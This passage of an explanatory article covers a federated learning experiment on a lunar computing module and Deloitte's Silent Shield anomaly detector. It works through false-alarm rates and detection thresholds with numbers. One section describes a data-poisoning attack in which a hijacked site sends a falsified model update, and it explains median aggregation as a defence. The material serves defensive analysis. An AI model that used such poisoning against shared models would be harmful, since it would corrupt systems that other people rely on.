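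Yang, Javadi and colleagues (2026) list limited power, unequal hardware and changing connections as the main obstacles to federated learning in orbit. All three apply to a module that shares a rover's solar panel. The Space Review's *AI and Army astronauts*, a legal essay on medical AI in space, recommends having weaker computers train smaller versions of the shared model, which could help with the difference in computing power between HPE's module and a server on Earth.

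### What three sites can show

FLUID could show that computers on Earth, in orbit and on the Moon can exchange updates, cope with missed communication windows and produce one shared model. That would be a real engineering result, but little evidence of how a network of dozens of rovers and satellites would perform. The three sites also differ in their data, hardware and links, so if the model worked badly on the Moon, NASA would need to repeat the training on Earth with copies of the same data to find out why.

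To find out whether the lunar data help, NASA could train the model once with the Moon's updates and once without, then test both versions on lunar examples that neither had used. The test would need a fair number of examples, because a small improvement could be due to chance. Suppose the version trained without the Moon's updates gets 160 of 200 right, and the version trained with them gets 168, fixing 16 mistakes and making eight new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

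### False updates

Federated learning also lets an attacker damage all the sites by breaking into one. The Space Review lists this risk, called data poisoning, among the method's weaknesses. If someone took over the lunar module and reported a change of +20 instead of +0.40, the Moon's 5% weight would reduce it to +1.0, and the shared parameter would jump from 0.500 to 1.526. A bit flipped by accident could have the same effect.

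The coordinator could use the median (the middle value) instead of the average. The median of −0.04, +0.04 and +20 is +0.04, so the false report has little effect. But the median of the honest reports is also +0.04, so the Moon's real data would have had no more influence than the attack. With only three sites, the coordinator can't easily tell a false update from a correct but unusual one. Knowing whether somebody has broken into the module would help, and Silent Shield is meant to detect that.

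### What Silent Shield watches

Silent Shield analyzes data from a spacecraft and alerts its operators to abnormal activity in near real time, according to Deloitte's release, carried in SatNow's *Deloitte Launches Silent Shield to Strengthen Satellite Cybersecurity*. Deloitte doesn't appear to have published a full list of the data Silent Shield uses. On HPE's module, the obvious candidates are incoming commands, logins, network traffic and the list of running programs. Some readings, such as processor load, would also help HPE monitor for hardware faults.

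Silent Shield runs on separate equipment aboard Deloitte's first satellite, Deloitte-1. A one-way diode lets it receive data from the satellite but not send anything back (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit*), so an attacker who took over Silent Shield couldn't use it to attack the satellite.

The lunar version probably lacks this protection, because it will run on the same computer it monitors. In April, Deloitte (2026) announced that it was working on a software-only version for satellites already in service, and HPE's module may well use something similar. Software is much easier to add than a separate box, but an attacker with full control of the module could disable the software or feed it false data. FLIP could provide a partial check by monitoring the module's network traffic from outside.

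### How anomaly detection works

Some security programs look for the known traces of earlier attacks. Anomaly detection instead compares current behavior with normal behavior, so it can catch a new kind of attack. Suppose the module normally sends 40 messages per minute over the rover's network, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 4. The program calculates how unusual each new reading is:

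z = (reading − average) / standard deviation

A reading of 60 gives z = (60 − 40) / 4 = 5, which is very unusual. The program raises an alarm if the absolute value of z exceeds a chosen threshold.

Combinations of readings can be more informative than single ones. A processor load of 95% is normal during a benchmark but suspicious when HPE has scheduled no work. HardverFokusz.hu calls Silent Shield a neural network, which would be well suited to detecting such patterns. One common type of neural network compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the originals. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests a problem. Deloitte hasn't said whether Silent Shield works this way.

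### False alarms

A detector that checks one reading per minute makes 20,160 checks in two weeks, so even a tiny error rate produces false alarms. The table assumes that the readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that an attack adds 14 messages per minute, or 3.5 standard deviations:

| Alarm threshold (z) | False alarms in two weeks | Chance of catching the attack in one reading |
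|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 69% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 7% |

A longer attack is easier to catch because it affects more readings. At a threshold of 4, the chance of catching it would rise from 31% with one reading to 97.5% with ten, if the readings varied independently. The detector could also require two unusual readings in a row before raising an alarm.

Silent Shield will probably do worse at first than the table suggests, because nobody knows how this module normally behaves on the Moon. Heat, radiation, power cuts and lost signals could cause readings that never occurred in the laboratory. The software could spend the first few days learning what is normal, but that would take up a good part of a two-week mission, and it would learn to treat any intrusion already under way as normal.

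### Deloitte's tests in orbit

Deloitte invested $10 million over five years in Deloitte-1, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and launched it in March 2025 as the first of nine planned satellites. Its engineers then simulated attacks on it. *Deloitte demonstrates technologies to protect satellites from cyber attacks*, a report on the website of Ukraine's space center, mentions 20 tests. Deloitte claims that Silent Shield flagged the threats "promptly and accurately", in Space Daily's words.

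Deloitte doesn't appear to have published a detection rate or a count of false alarms, so outsiders can't check that claim. Even if Silent Shield caught all 20 simulated attacks, the 95% lower bound on its true detection rate for similar attacks would be only 86%. Deloitte's engineers presumably knew what their own attacks would look like, so a test by an outside team would be more convincing. HardverFokusz.hu links Silent Shield to experience from earlier space station missions, but that experience probably comes from HPE's computers, since the tests Deloitte has described took place on its own satellite.

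A real attack on the module is unlikely during two weeks on the Moon, so Deloitte will have to simulate attacks there too. It could keep the timing secret from the people who read the alarms, and count the false alarms on days without a test.

Deloitte eventually wants satellites to carry out pre-approved defensive measures without waiting for people on the ground, according to Kratos' *AI-Powered On-Orbit Intrusion Detection Becomes a New Line of Defense*. This makes some sense for the module, because engineers might otherwise not see an alarm for hours, until the next communication window. But if each of the 54 false alarms in the table shut the module down until the next daily window, HPE would lose most of the mission. It would lose much less time by stopping only the suspicious program and keeping a record for the engineers.
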